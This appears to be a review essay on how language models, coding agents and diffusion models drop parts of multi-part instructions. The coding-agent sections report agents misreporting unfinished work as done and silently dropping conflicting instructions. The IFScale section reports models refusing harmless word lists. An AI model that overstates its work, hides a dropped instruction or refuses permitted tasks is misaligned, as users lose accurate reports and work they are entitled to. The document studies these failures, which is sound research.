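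Most models' reports still read well. An LLM judge scored them for coherence, and the scores barely fell as the lists grew and the reports left out more of the listed words. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were the exceptions. With a list of 500 words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

### Early words and late words

Psychologists call an advantage for early items primacy and an advantage for late items recency. IFScale shows primacy on long lists. On lists of 250 words, the late/early error ratio was above 1 in 21 of the 23 model settings that Jaroslawicz and colleagues tabulated, and on lists of 500 words it was above 1 in all 23. On shorter lists the ratio is mostly noise. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratio of 0.17 at 100 words rests on about eight missed words across five reports.

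This is the best evidence so far that something other than difficulty determines which clauses models satisfy. Models can include any of these words when the list is short, and each list is sampled from the same vocabulary, so the late words should be no harder than the early ones.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues conclude that primacy peaks with lists of around 150 to 200 words and then fades, as models start to fail uniformly across longer lists. The ratio of late to early errors is a poor guide here, because it must approach 1 when a model misses nearly everything. At 500 words, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a ratio of 1.17, but it included only 8.5% of the words. If its rate for the middle third of the list was halfway between the other two, it included about 16% of the early words and 1% of the late ones. A similar calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives 78% and 60%, so neither model was failing uniformly.

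A model may drop the late words in a list, however prominent they are, because it works through the list in order and ends the report too soon. This cause has little to do with attention. Recording where each word appears in the report would help to test this explanation.

### Newer models and longer lists

The original test has become too easy for newer models. Arize, a company that sells tools for evaluating and monitoring AI systems, reran it in May 2026 and reported the results in a blog post, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Arize first repeated the test on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores were within 3 percentage points of the originals on short lists and within about 10 points at 500 words.

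The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize built a vocabulary of 10,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words on lists of 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000.

DeepSeek failed as the older models had, by silently leaving words out. The others mostly failed in different ways:

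- GPT-5.5 sometimes declined politely, or began a report and stopped partway with an explanation that the list was too long.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro spent its whole output budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report.
- Claude Opus 4.7 refused outright when the list contained combinations of words that looked dangerous, such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Arize removed such words with a moderation tool and still had to retry many prompts. In the reports it did write, Opus also forgot some words.

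A half-finished report is harder to notice than a refusal or an empty page, since the explanation may come only at the end.

Arize puts the new limit at about 2,000 words, up from 200 to 300 a year earlier. The tenfold gain fits GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but DeepSeek's limit of 750 is only about three times the old one. The samples were small, with 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek across all list lengths. Arize also sells verification, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that long prompts now work but need verification. It released its code and data and said it intended to write a formal paper, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The post doesn't compare early and late words, so it doesn't show whether primacy persists in the newer models.

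### Why a few mixed rules are harder than thousands of words

GPT-5.5 included 99% of the 5,000 words required in a report, but in Vasileva's test it completed fewer than half of the prompts once they had seven rules. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because a report missing 50 of the 5,000 words would score zero if it had to include them all. Even when each requirement is scored separately, GPT-5.5 did much worse on Vasileva's eight-rule prompts, where it met only 80% of the rules.

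Each word is also an easy requirement to meet, and the report has no length limit, so it can grow to fit them all. Adding one more requirement, such as a 400-word limit, would make it impossible to include all 500 words on an IFScale list.

Rules of different kinds interfere with each other even when they are compatible. Purpura and colleagues looked for pairs of clauses where success on one was correlated with failure on the other. In nearly all of their seven models, responses that used the given keywords tended to miss a target for reading ease, probably because the keywords were long or unusual. The correlation between success on the two clauses was −0.28 in Llama 3.3 70B and −0.32 in Mixtral. In Qwen3 8B, responses in the data format JSON tended to leave out a required opening marker (−0.53), probably because the marker had to come before the JSON, which has its own fixed beginning.

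A reasoning model can also check a list of words by repeating one method as often as its output limit allows, while twelve mixed rules may need twelve methods. Even a few mixed rules still cause trouble for recent models. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn requests, all 14 models did worse with each added constraint.

The number of clauses is therefore a poor measure of how demanding a request is. Arize suggests that developers can now put 2,000 instructions in a file for a coding agent, but such instructions are more like Vasileva's rules than a word list, because many apply only in certain situations and some limit what others allow. Arize acknowledges that word inclusion is a proxy and doesn't prove that models follow every kind of instruction.

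### Several questions in one message

Users often put several questions in one message, which is another kind of list. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Compound-QA*, built 1,500 such messages and tested nine open models on them. They list skipped questions as one of three typical errors but don't say how often models skipped one. They also had two models answer the same questions together and one at a time. The answers to questions asked together were much shorter, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, rated them worse.

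Hou and colleagues then moved each question to the first, middle and last place in a set of three. They report that models do best at the start and worst in the middle, but the evidence is weak. Averaged over the three questions, InternLM's answers matched or beat the reference answer 50% of the time in first place, 45% in the middle and 50% in last place. Llama's figures were 41%, 40% and 40%, apparently on only 100 messages.

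In a newer, better-designed study, *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model answered correctly three times out of three when asked alone. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these questions in one prompt without changing the wording. Accuracy fell on every dataset except two that need little reasoning. Even Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points on graduate-level science questions when given ten at once.

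The models were thinking less about each question. For *k* questions in a prompt, the reasoning devoted to one of them shrank roughly as

$$\frac{\text{reasoning tokens with } k \text{ questions}}{\text{reasoning tokens when asked alone}} \approx k^{m}$$

where the median *m* across open models and datasets was −0.54. With ten questions, each therefore got about 29% of its usual reasoning. Nearly all the responses ended well within the length limit, so the models weren't running out of room.

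Models cut their reasoning by about the same share on easy and hard questions, but the cut caused more failures on the hard ones. The questions that failed were mostly those that needed long reasoning when asked alone, and the same ones tended to fail again in other groupings and orders. A model's losses on each question at one prompt length correlated at 0.81 with its losses at another, while different models' losses at the same length correlated at 0.24. A question's difficulty for a particular model is therefore a fairly good predictor of whether it will fail when grouped with others.

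Position had a smaller effect. With 20 maths problems in a prompt, most models spent fewer tokens on the later ones and lost more accuracy on them. Qwen3.8 27B was an exception, and its accuracy stayed steady across positions. It also cut its reasoning least, keeping about 70% of its reasoning per question when given ten questions (a median *m* of −0.15). This fits the idea that primacy in long lists comes from declining effort towards the end.

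Some models also left out questions. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the researchers often couldn't match answers to questions, mostly because the model had returned fewer answers than there were problems.

### When clauses differ or conflict

The evidence for primacy is weaker when the clauses differ in kind. On lists of up to 20 mixed clauses, Purpura and colleagues found primacy in the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models but recency in Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They suggest that differences in architecture explain this, but can't check it for the closed models.

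Their method exaggerates primacy. The success rate for first place averages over prompts of every length, while the rate for twentieth place comes only from prompts with 20 clauses. Nearly all the models did worse on prompts with more than 15 clauses, so later places would have lower success rates even if order had no effect. The recency results are harder to dismiss because this bias works against them. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 prompts should have a twentieth clause, which may be why compliance in Claude and Gemini peaked at place 19 and fell sharply at place 20.

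The kind of clause could matter far more than its position. When asked, DeepSeek-R1 8B answered in JSON 97% of the time but organised the text into dashed lists only 7% of the time. *Order Matters* (2025) found that the models it tested did better overall when the clauses ran from hard to easy, but did worse in that order on clauses about content and about how the text starts or ends.

Conflicting clauses are a different test, in which position may affect which clause a model follows. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 100 detailed writing requests and added a clause to each that contradicted an existing one. For example, an email might have to open with both a set greeting and an apology. For three kinds of conflict, they placed the new clause either before or after the original, and models were more likely to follow whichever came later.

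Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, found the opposite in a much larger test of 14 open models. Their tasks included naming data fields under contradictory capitalization rules, and a program checked which rule the model followed. When both rules were in the same message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When each rule had its own message, they followed the first 23% to 63% of the time. For Qwen3-14B without reasoning, putting the same rules in separate messages, in the same order, cut the first rule's share from 85% to 26%.

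The two studies may disagree because they used different models or different layouts. The requests in ConInstruct average 139 words and contain many other clauses, while Laddha and colleagues used short, separate lines. No test has varied the layout and the models separately.

Order can also matter little when instructions conflict. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small models two opposing personas in one prompt, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser. Swapping the order of the personas had only a small effect compared with changing the personas themselves or how the prompt combined them.

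A model that follows one of two conflicting instructions may not tell the user that it dropped the other. Faced with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned them in only 45% of cases. Both were good at spotting conflicts when asked to look for them. Lee and colleagues found the same gap. The models they tested raised the conflict in 96% of answers when asked about it directly, but in only half of their answers to ordinary tasks. Instructing GPT-4o to check for conflicts first made it ask for clarification on 96% of the conflicting requests in ConInstruct, but also on 40% of those with no conflict.

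The effect of position on salience therefore varies. Early items in a long list of similar ones are less likely to be dropped. Among mixed clauses, whether an early or late position helps depends on the model, and between conflicting clauses, the favored position can reverse when a message is split in two. The strength of the effect may vary even when its direction is steady. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that primacy in Google's Gemma 4 was about five times as strong under some test conditions as under others.

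*Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues that primacy is mathematically unavoidable in language models that process text in order, because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. This bias towards early text may be real, but the recency results show that other influences can outweigh it. Training is probably one of them. Li and colleagues compared Qwen3 8B with a version further trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The two have the same architecture, yet the retrained version cut its reasoning on late questions much more sharply.

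## The main task is done and the side instruction is dropped

The words on an IFScale list all count equally, and so do the rules in one of Vasileva's prompts. In everyday requests, one part usually matters more than the rest. For example, someone asks for a summary or a bug fix and adds a rule about its form or how to do the work. If models favour the prominent part of a request, we would expect them to do the task and drop the rule.

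### Formatting rules with extra work attached

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, took 90 prompts from IFEval, most of which combine a writing task with one formatting rule, such as using only capital letters, avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. Mittal then added a second task to each prompt: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more school arithmetic problems, or a news article to summarise. Programs checked the rule and the second task separately, and the whole study covered over 8,000 prompts. The table gives the share of answers that obeyed the rule:

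| Second task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| News summary | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

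Mittal reports losses of 2 to 21%, while those in this table range from about 1 point to 19.5 points. The rows with several problems are the least reliable. Their percentages are consistent with samples of 90 and 54 answers per model, compared with about 270 for a single problem, and a smaller sample may happen to contain easier or harder rules.

Mittal explains the losses by analogy with prospective memory, psychologists' term for remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. People forget more often when a demanding task comes in between, and less often when an obvious cue appears at the right moment. If models behave similarly, harder second tasks should cause more failures, and a prominent reminder should prevent them. Models should also break rules that apply only at the end of the answer more often than rules that apply at every word.

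The results fit the last of these predictions best. With one arithmetic problem added, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points in DeepSeek and by 17 in the other two models. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words barely changed, apart from an 11-point drop for commas in DeepSeek. These figures are rough because each kind of rule was tested with only six prompts, run three times each. A 50-point drop is therefore nine answers out of 18. Llama's largest drop, also 50 points, was on answering in JSON. Mittal treats this as an end-of-answer rule, but it applies to the whole answer.

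Harder tasks did not reliably lower compliance more. o4-mini's compliance fell more with a trivia question than with an arithmetic problem, and DeepSeek's was higher with three problems than with one. The analogy is also loose in one respect, since the rule stays in the prompt and the model can draw on it at every word. Mittal suggests that the second task crowds the rule out of the model's internal state, but the study didn't examine that state.

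### Which task the rule covers

One prompt asks for a rap about Alexander the Great that ends with "Peace!", with no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini wrote the rap, ended it with "Peace!" and put the summary underneath. The checker failed the answer because it didn't end with "Peace!". The model could have put the summary first, but it did end the rap as asked.

Another prompt is a request for exactly three names for a black and white dog, in bullet points. o4-mini listed three names and then worked through a problem about balloons in four more bullet points, so the checker counted seven.

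Other failures are less excusable. When told not to use commas "in your response", DeepSeek rewrote a sentence without any but then used two in the arithmetic.

Mittal read 187 failures in which the model got the second task right but broke a rule it had followed when there was no second task. The four largest categories account for 169 of these failures and mostly describe answers that followed the rule in one part and broke it in another. "Forgetting" is a questionable name for this, because the model did apply the rule to the task it came with, and the wording sometimes allows the rule to be read as covering only that task.

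A narrow reading, in which the model applies a rule only to the first task, also predicts which rules it will break. It will almost always break a rule about the closing phrase, because the answer to the second task comes last. It will still follow a ban on a particular word as long as the second answer doesn't need that word. Mittal's pattern across rules therefore can't distinguish a memory-like failure from a narrow reading of the rule.

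### What the reminder adds

Mittal also wrote a version of each prompt that states the rule under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", gives the task, and ends with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. With this version, compliance was between 90% and 100% for every model and task. It rose by an average of 18 percentage points for o4-mini, 17 for DeepSeek and 13 for Llama.

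In most cases this was higher than compliance with no second task, which is suspicious. A reminder that prevented forgetting should only return compliance to its starting level. The likely reason is that the new prompts leave out the original writing task. A prompt that had asked for an article in capital letters plus a trivia answer now asked only for a trivia answer in capital letters. With trivia questions, the average answer shrank from 558 tokens to 248. The model therefore had less text in which to break the rule and only one task to apply it to. The new prompts also restate each rule in standard wording. Mittal acknowledges that the study didn't test these changes one at a time, so the recovery to 90–100% is weak evidence about salience.

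A smaller experiment in the same study switches only the closing reminder on and off. Each prompt asks for a short text on a neutral topic with one, two, three or five formatting rules, and adds zero, one or three arithmetic problems. The table gives the share of answers that obeyed every rule:

| Model | Without reminder | With reminder | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 82.8% | 5.8 |
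| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 77.5% | 79.2% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.7% | 94.2% | 2.5 |

Each setting had about 120 prompts, so DeepSeek's gain amounts to two answers and Llama's to three. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. The reminder raised DeepSeek's compliance by 30 points in one group of ten prompts and lowered it by 30 points in another.

This experiment probably understates what a reminder can do. It left out the closing-phrase and JSON rules, where compliance had fallen most, and it labeled the rules "Constraint 1", "Constraint 2" and so on, which already made them conspicuous. With a single rule, the models seldom failed even without the reminder. A reminder might help more with a rule buried in a long paragraph, but Mittal did not measure that cleanly. Vasileva's planning prompts should also keep rules in view, but they helped little too.

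The extra arithmetic had a larger effect than the reminder. Going from no problems to three lowered full compliance by 18 points for o4-mini, 15 for DeepSeek and 11 for Llama, averaged over the different numbers of rules. Part of this drop may again come from the model applying some rules only to the paragraph. If a rule sets the number of bullet points, those in the working of a problem also count toward the total.

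### What the rule costs the task

A formatting rule can also make the task itself harder. On single arithmetic problems, adding a rule lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9% for o4-mini, from 87.8% to 84.4% for DeepSeek and from 94.4% to 83.3% for Llama. The models lost 6 to 10 points on multiple-choice questions and almost nothing on trivia. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right. For arithmetic problems, the checking program takes the last number in a response as the answer, so if a required postscript contains a number, the program would take that number instead.

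Mittal's most dramatic result compares o4-mini's 93% on single arithmetic problems without a formatting rule to its 27% on chains of three problems with a rule. Mittal never ran the chains without a rule, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the extra problems. If a chain counts as correct only when all three answers are right, independent errors alone would bring 93% down to about 81%. A heavier load can't fully explain the drop either, because o4-mini scored 54% on chains of five. The 2,048-token output limit, which for o4-mini includes its reasoning, may also have cut some answers short. The single problems are the fair comparison, and there the rule lowered scores by 3 to 11 points.

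### Coding agents and the rules of a project

A coding agent is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The user gives the agent a task, the scaffold's maker gives it standing instructions, and files in the repository (the project's folder of code) may add rules on anything from variable names to the wording of commit messages. Most coding benchmarks only run tests on the finished code, and an agent can pass those tests while ignoring the other instructions.

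*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to score whether an agent follows the rules as well as whether it completes the task. It contains 217 tasks for three scaffolds. An agent based on GPT-5.1 did each task 16 times, GPT-5.1 turned the records of those runs into a list of yes-or-no checks, and people helped review the list. Of the 7,098 checks, about 33 per task, some 79% concern formats, styles and policies, and 12.5% concern whether the agent wrote the required code. Three LLM judges read the full record of each run, including the commands, and marked every check that applied. An agent can therefore fail a check for something it did along the way, even if the final code is right.

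The eight models passed 80% to 86% of the checks on average but passed every check in only 10% to 28% of runs. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on both measures. If its failures had been independent, a pass rate of 85.6% on 33 checks would have produced a perfect run less than 1% of the time, not 28%, so its failures were concentrated in some runs or on some checks.

The per-check and all-check rates both combine checks on the task with checks on the rules. The difference between them therefore doesn't show a gap between solving the task and obeying the rules, which is how Ding and colleagues describe it. An agent that followed the style guide perfectly but wrote broken code would also have a high per-check rate and a low all-check rate.

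In 32 extra tasks, two sources of instructions deliberately contradicted each other. Agents followed the user over the project file 67% to 96% of the time, and the scaffold's standing instructions over the project file 61% to 94% of the time. A rule in a project file is therefore the most likely to be overridden in a conflict, although none of the main tasks contain contradictions.

The researchers also told four models which checks they had failed and let them try again. The share of flawless runs rose by 7 to 17 percentage points, with Claude Opus 4.5's share rising from 38.4% to 45.6%. The agents could evidently meet some of the rules they had missed. However, the researchers had no comparison group that tried again without the feedback, and over half of the second attempts still failed at least one check.

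A more basic problem with project files is that an agent may never open them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study in which agents without a reminder opened a project's policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. It also cites an analysis of 1,650 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code in which the structure of the instruction file had no detectable effect on compliance. Agents in that analysis complied less as they wrote more functions in a session, a result the analyst treated as exploratory. This decline resembles the effect of Mittal's extra arithmetic.

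### One bug to fix and one rule to obey

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two-part request more directly. Each of its 303 tasks has one bug to fix and one rule to obey, adapted from code reviewers' comments on real projects. In one task, the software silently accepts a type of data it can't handle. The fix must raise an error, and the rule requires the error message to name the type. One program tests the fix and another tests the rule. A reference solution passes both, so the fix and the rule are compatible.

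Four models produced 644 working fixes, and 221 of these (34%) broke the rule. For GPT-5.5, the best of the four, it was 67 out of 227. The researchers also ran every task without stating the rule, which shows how often a fix obeys it by accident:

| Model | Working fixes that obey the rule: unstated | Stated | Bugs fixed: rule unstated | Stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.6% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 74.9% |
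| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.7% | 64.2% | 71.6% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54.2% | 64.4% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.8% | 46.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% |

Over half of the first three models' working fixes obeyed a rule that the model had never seen, so a model that passes a rule check would often have passed without being told the rule. Stating the rule could only reduce the share of fixes that broke it. That share fell by about a third for GPT-5.5 (15.9 points out of 45.4) and by about a quarter for the other two.

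Even so, the models may not have prioritized fixing the bug over following the rule. GPT-5.5 fixed 75% of the bugs and followed the rule in 70.5% of those fixes. GPT-5.4-mini had slightly more success with the rule than with the bug. Across the first three models, 206 attempts fixed the bug and broke the rule, but 293 didn't fix the bug at all. Neglected rules often turn up in finished tasks partly because people look for them there. To show a preference, the researchers would also need to know how often the models could follow each rule by itself.

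The last two columns show the same kind of loss that Mittal found. All four models fixed fewer bugs when they also had a rule to obey, and GPT-5.4-mini dropped by 10 points. Each model had only one attempt per task in each condition, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *ANCHOR* that adding about eight rules per task did not, on average, make agents complete fewer tasks. They gave agents 358 programming tasks, with and without rules such as which files to change, what to test and what to report. Across 14 pairings of model and scaffold, the share of completed tasks was an average of 0.7 percentage points higher with the rules.

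Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results. It completed 43.6% of the tasks, obeyed 70.1% of the individual rules and passed every check in 19.0% of tasks. It therefore completed at least 24.6% of the tasks while failing one or more checks, which is more than half of the tasks it completed. Requiring an agent to pass every check is a little harsh, because an agent also fails if it gives up a minor rule for a more important one, as some of the instructions require.

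An LLM then assigned causes to 20,726 failures from the 14 pairings. It labelled 38% of them "not perceived", 22% "deprioritized" and only 5% as limits of capability. The LLM inferred these labels from the text of each rule and the judge's reasoning, so they are weaker evidence that models select clauses by salience than measurements would be. An agent that never registers a rule may leave the same record as one that loses track of it halfway, and Zhu and colleagues warn against reading the labels as causes.

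### Leaving things out and doing forbidden things

Agents seem better at avoiding forbidden actions than at completing required ones. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), which tested teams of coding agents, no run edited a secrets file that the instructions singled out as off limits. The newest models made 34 errors in choosing which files to change, and all of them came from leaving required files untouched. In *ANCHOR*, agents obeyed 69% of the rules on security and dangerous operations and 67% of the rules on the scope of changes. An agent can satisfy many of the rules in both groups by doing nothing. Agents obeyed only 50% of the rules on workflow, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it.

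*Harness-IF* by Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) scored 12 models on 256 rules in multi-turn coding sessions and found a much smaller advantage for bans. The models broke 23.8% of the rules that demanded something and 20.8% of the rules that banned or capped something. Demands accounted for 77% of the failures, but they were also over three times as common as bans and caps.

Models' habits may explain why they almost always obeyed Mittal's bans but not these. Huang and colleagues identified rules that go against what models do by default, partly by running the tasks with the rules removed. All 12 models scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on these rules than they did overall. Obeying a word ban often takes no effort, as in Vasileva's test, but a coding agent has many habits that a ban can conflict with. The exact rates are uncertain because an LLM judge was involved in 87% of the verdicts, and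 an earlier version of it agreed with people only 69% of the time.

Checks outside the model can catch some of these omissions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a tool that turns a project's instruction file into automatic checks. Agents followed the rules 88.3% of the time with the tool, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

### Unfinished work reported as finished

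A user can fix an omission if the agent reports it. But in *ANCHOR*, agents obeyed only 41% of reporting rules, such as listing the commands they had run, which was the lowest rate of any category. The true figure may be lower, because the LLM judge tended to accept reports that covered only some of the required items.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent did. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes and misreported its own work in 23%. The overall rate of such episodes fell over time, but these two problems made up a growing share of them. The study counts only failures that developers complained about in the conversation, so it misses omissions they didn't notice because the work appeared successful.

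Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked a random sample of 435 reports against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Some of these claims were wrong counts or mistaken explanations and did not hide missing work.

Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that an agent had retracted after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated the success of the work, including 32% that overstated its completeness. In one session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong branch, so the pull request the user wanted updated was unchanged. In another session, the user wanted new, rebuilt and recovered database tables to have the same indexes. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete",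 but its code skipped the indexes for tables that already had a certain kind of key.

The tests in these sessions did pass, and the missing part was somewhere that neither the tests nor a quick look would reach. Agents may neglect what is least visible in the output. Selective detection would explain this equally well, since an agent that leaves out something obvious will usually fail a test and keep working before it writes its report.

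Inaccurate reports tend to be ones in which the agent claims to have finished. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, compared final reports with the records of the work. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records.

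Agents can often supply the missing information when asked. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked agents on 37 coding tasks about the state of the work, including failed attempts and unresolved risks. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. Readers who had the full record could answer 92.7%, while readers who had only the agents' reports could answer 52.0%. Asking an agent about each requirement is therefore likely to reveal more than its summary does.

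## Missing objects in images from early diffusion models

Early text-to-image models, which produce an image from a written prompt, left out objects they were asked to draw. These omissions are easy to see, whereas the rules that coding agents break are often hard to see in the finished work. When asked for a cat and a dog, the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available model from 2022, often drew only the cat. Each object is a separate part of the request, so drawing one animal is partial compliance. These models are now well out of date, but they are still useful evidence because researchers could measure how much each word influenced each part of the picture, and could change the wording while keeping everything else the same.

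### How a prompt steers the image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, meaning it learns to remove noise. During training, a program compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and adds random noise to it. A network then learns to predict the noise from the noisy latent and the picture's caption.

To make a new image, the model starts with a latent of pure noise. The network predicts the noise, using the user's prompt as the caption, and the model removes some of it. The model repeats this about 50 times, and a decoder turns the final latent into a picture. The early steps settle the layout, and the later ones mostly add detail.

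The prompt goes through a text encoder, which turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. At every step, the network compares each patch of the latent with each token, a process known as cross-attention. The weight that patch *p* gives to token *n* is

$$A_{pn} = \frac{\exp(q_p \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_p \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

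where *q* is a vector computed from the patch, *k* is a vector computed from the token, and *d* is their length. A patch that gives most of its weight to "cat" takes most of its information from that word and tends to become part of a cat. The weights for one word across all the patches form its attention map, which shows where in the picture the word has influence.

### Catastrophic neglect

*Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "catastrophic neglect" for cases where the model leaves out one or more of the subjects in the prompt. For example, given "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", Stable Diffusion drew a bowl but no cat. The paper treats wrong colours as a separate problem, in which the object appears but the colour meant for it is applied to something else.

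The formula allows one subject to take over. Each patch's weights must add up to 1 across the tokens, but a token's weights across the patches have no required total. Every patch can therefore favour "bowl", leaving "cat" with no effect on the picture. The problem is worse because the early steps set the layout. If a subject gets too little attention in those steps, the layout has no place for it, and the later steps won't add it.

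### Finding and boosting the neglected word

Chefer and colleagues' method corrects the latent while the model is still working on it, so it needs no retraining. At each of the first 25 steps, a program takes the attention map of every subject word on a 16 × 16 grid. It discards the weight on the token that marks the start of the prompt, which always gets a large share, and rescales the rest. It then smooths each map, so that a patch's value also depends on its neighbours, and computes

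$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{s}\left(1 - \max_{p}\tilde{A}_{ps}\right)$$

where *Ã*ₚₛ is the smoothed weight of subject *s* at patch *p*. Suppose the prompt is "a lion with a crown", and the map for "lion" peaks at 0.7 while the map for "crown" peaks at 0.2. The two values in brackets are 0.3 and 0.8, so the loss is 0.8 and comes from "crown". The program then shifts the latent *z* in the direction that lowers the loss:

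$$z' = z - \alpha\nabla_z\mathcal{L}$$

This raises the peak for "crown". If "lion" has the lower peak at the next step, the program boosts "lion" instead. At three points in the process, it also repeats the correction up to 20 times, until every subject's peak reaches a minimum. The minimum rises from 0.05 at the start to 0.5 after ten steps and 0.8 after twenty. Larger corrections at the start could move the latent so far from those the model was trained on that the image becomes incoherent.

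Without the smoothing, one patch on a rabbit's head could reach a very high weight for "crown", making the loss low even though the picture contained no full crown. This is similar to the answers that technically passed some of Vasileva's rules.

Chefer and colleagues compared their method with an existing one that multiplies a neglected word's attention map by a constant, and the existing method did not work nearly as well. If the object has no place in the layout, the map contains nothing worth multiplying. Their own method shifts the latent, so it can create a place for the object.

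The Attend-and-Excite paper tested 276 prompts that paired two animals, an animal and an object, or two objects, some with colours, and made 64 images for each. The usual score is CLIP's measure of similarity between the image and the prompt, but a picture of a cat can score well against "a cat and a dog". The paper therefore also scored each subject separately and kept the lower score. On this measure, Attend-and-Excite beat plain Stable Diffusion by at least 7% for every type of prompt. In a study with 65 people, it won 91% of the votes for pairs of animals and 77 to 78% for the other two types.

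Neither result measures how often both subjects appeared. The people chose the best of four methods, so even the images they preferred could have lacked a dog. The method also takes about two to three times as long per image, requires the subject words as input, and can't teach the model anything new. Unusual combinations, such as an elephant with a sombrero, tended to look like paintings, and Chefer and colleagues left relations such as "riding on" unsolved.

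Models built on Stable Diffusion also left out requested objects. In *Grounded Compositional and Diverse Text-to-3D with Pretrained Multi-View Diffusion Model*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2024) found missing subjects in a model that draws an object from four sides as a basis for 3D shapes. They applied nearly the same loss to attention maps averaged over the four views.

### How often objects went missing

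In *Repairing Catastrophic-Neglect in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Attention-Guided Feature Enhancement*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2024) counted Stable Diffusion 2.1's failures by eye. They took 80 everyday objects and had GPT-3.5 combine them into 3,160 prompts with two objects and 3,160 with three. The model got 2.5% of the single-object prompts wrong, 50.4% of the two-object prompts and 86.0% of the three-object prompts. A missing object accounted for 93.4% of the errors with two objects and 94.0% of those with three. In the rest, the model blended several objects into one.

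Independent errors can't explain this. If the model drew each object 97.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would fail about 5% of the two-object prompts and 7% of the three-object prompts. The single-object figure comes from only 80 prompts, and GPT-3.5 made some of the longer prompts harder by adding interactions between the objects, but neither could plausibly account for the difference between 5% and 50%. Adding another object to the prompt makes the model much more likely to leave out one it can draw by itself.

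Chang and colleagues then built a repair tool, Patcher, that changes only the prompt. It uses CLIP to detect which object is missing and makes that object's description more specific. For example, it might turn "donut" into "hollow-centered donut", or "bird" into "eagle". It then generates a new image and checks again. The table gives the share of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 that a majority of three human judges found correct:

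| Prompts | Unchanged | Attend-and-Excite | Patcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chefer and colleagues' pairs | 72.4% | 85.4% | 96.0% |
| Two everyday objects | 49.6% | 69.4% | 80.2% |
| Three everyday objects | 14.0% | 34.3% | 48.2% |

Patcher makes several attempts, which could inflate its results, but retrying doesn't seem to explain all of the gain. Another method that rewrote the prompts with GPT-3.5 and made up to eight attempts got only 69.1% of the two-object prompts right.

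Adding a few words about a neglected object often brings it back, which suggests that prominence in the prompt matters. Chang and colleagues propose that the added words work by evening out the attention between objects. When an added description fixed the image, the average gap in attention fell from 658 to 232 on their scale, and when it didn't, the gap rose from 808 to 887. However, an object that appears in the picture will have patches that attend to it, so the smaller gap may be as much a result of the repair as its cause.

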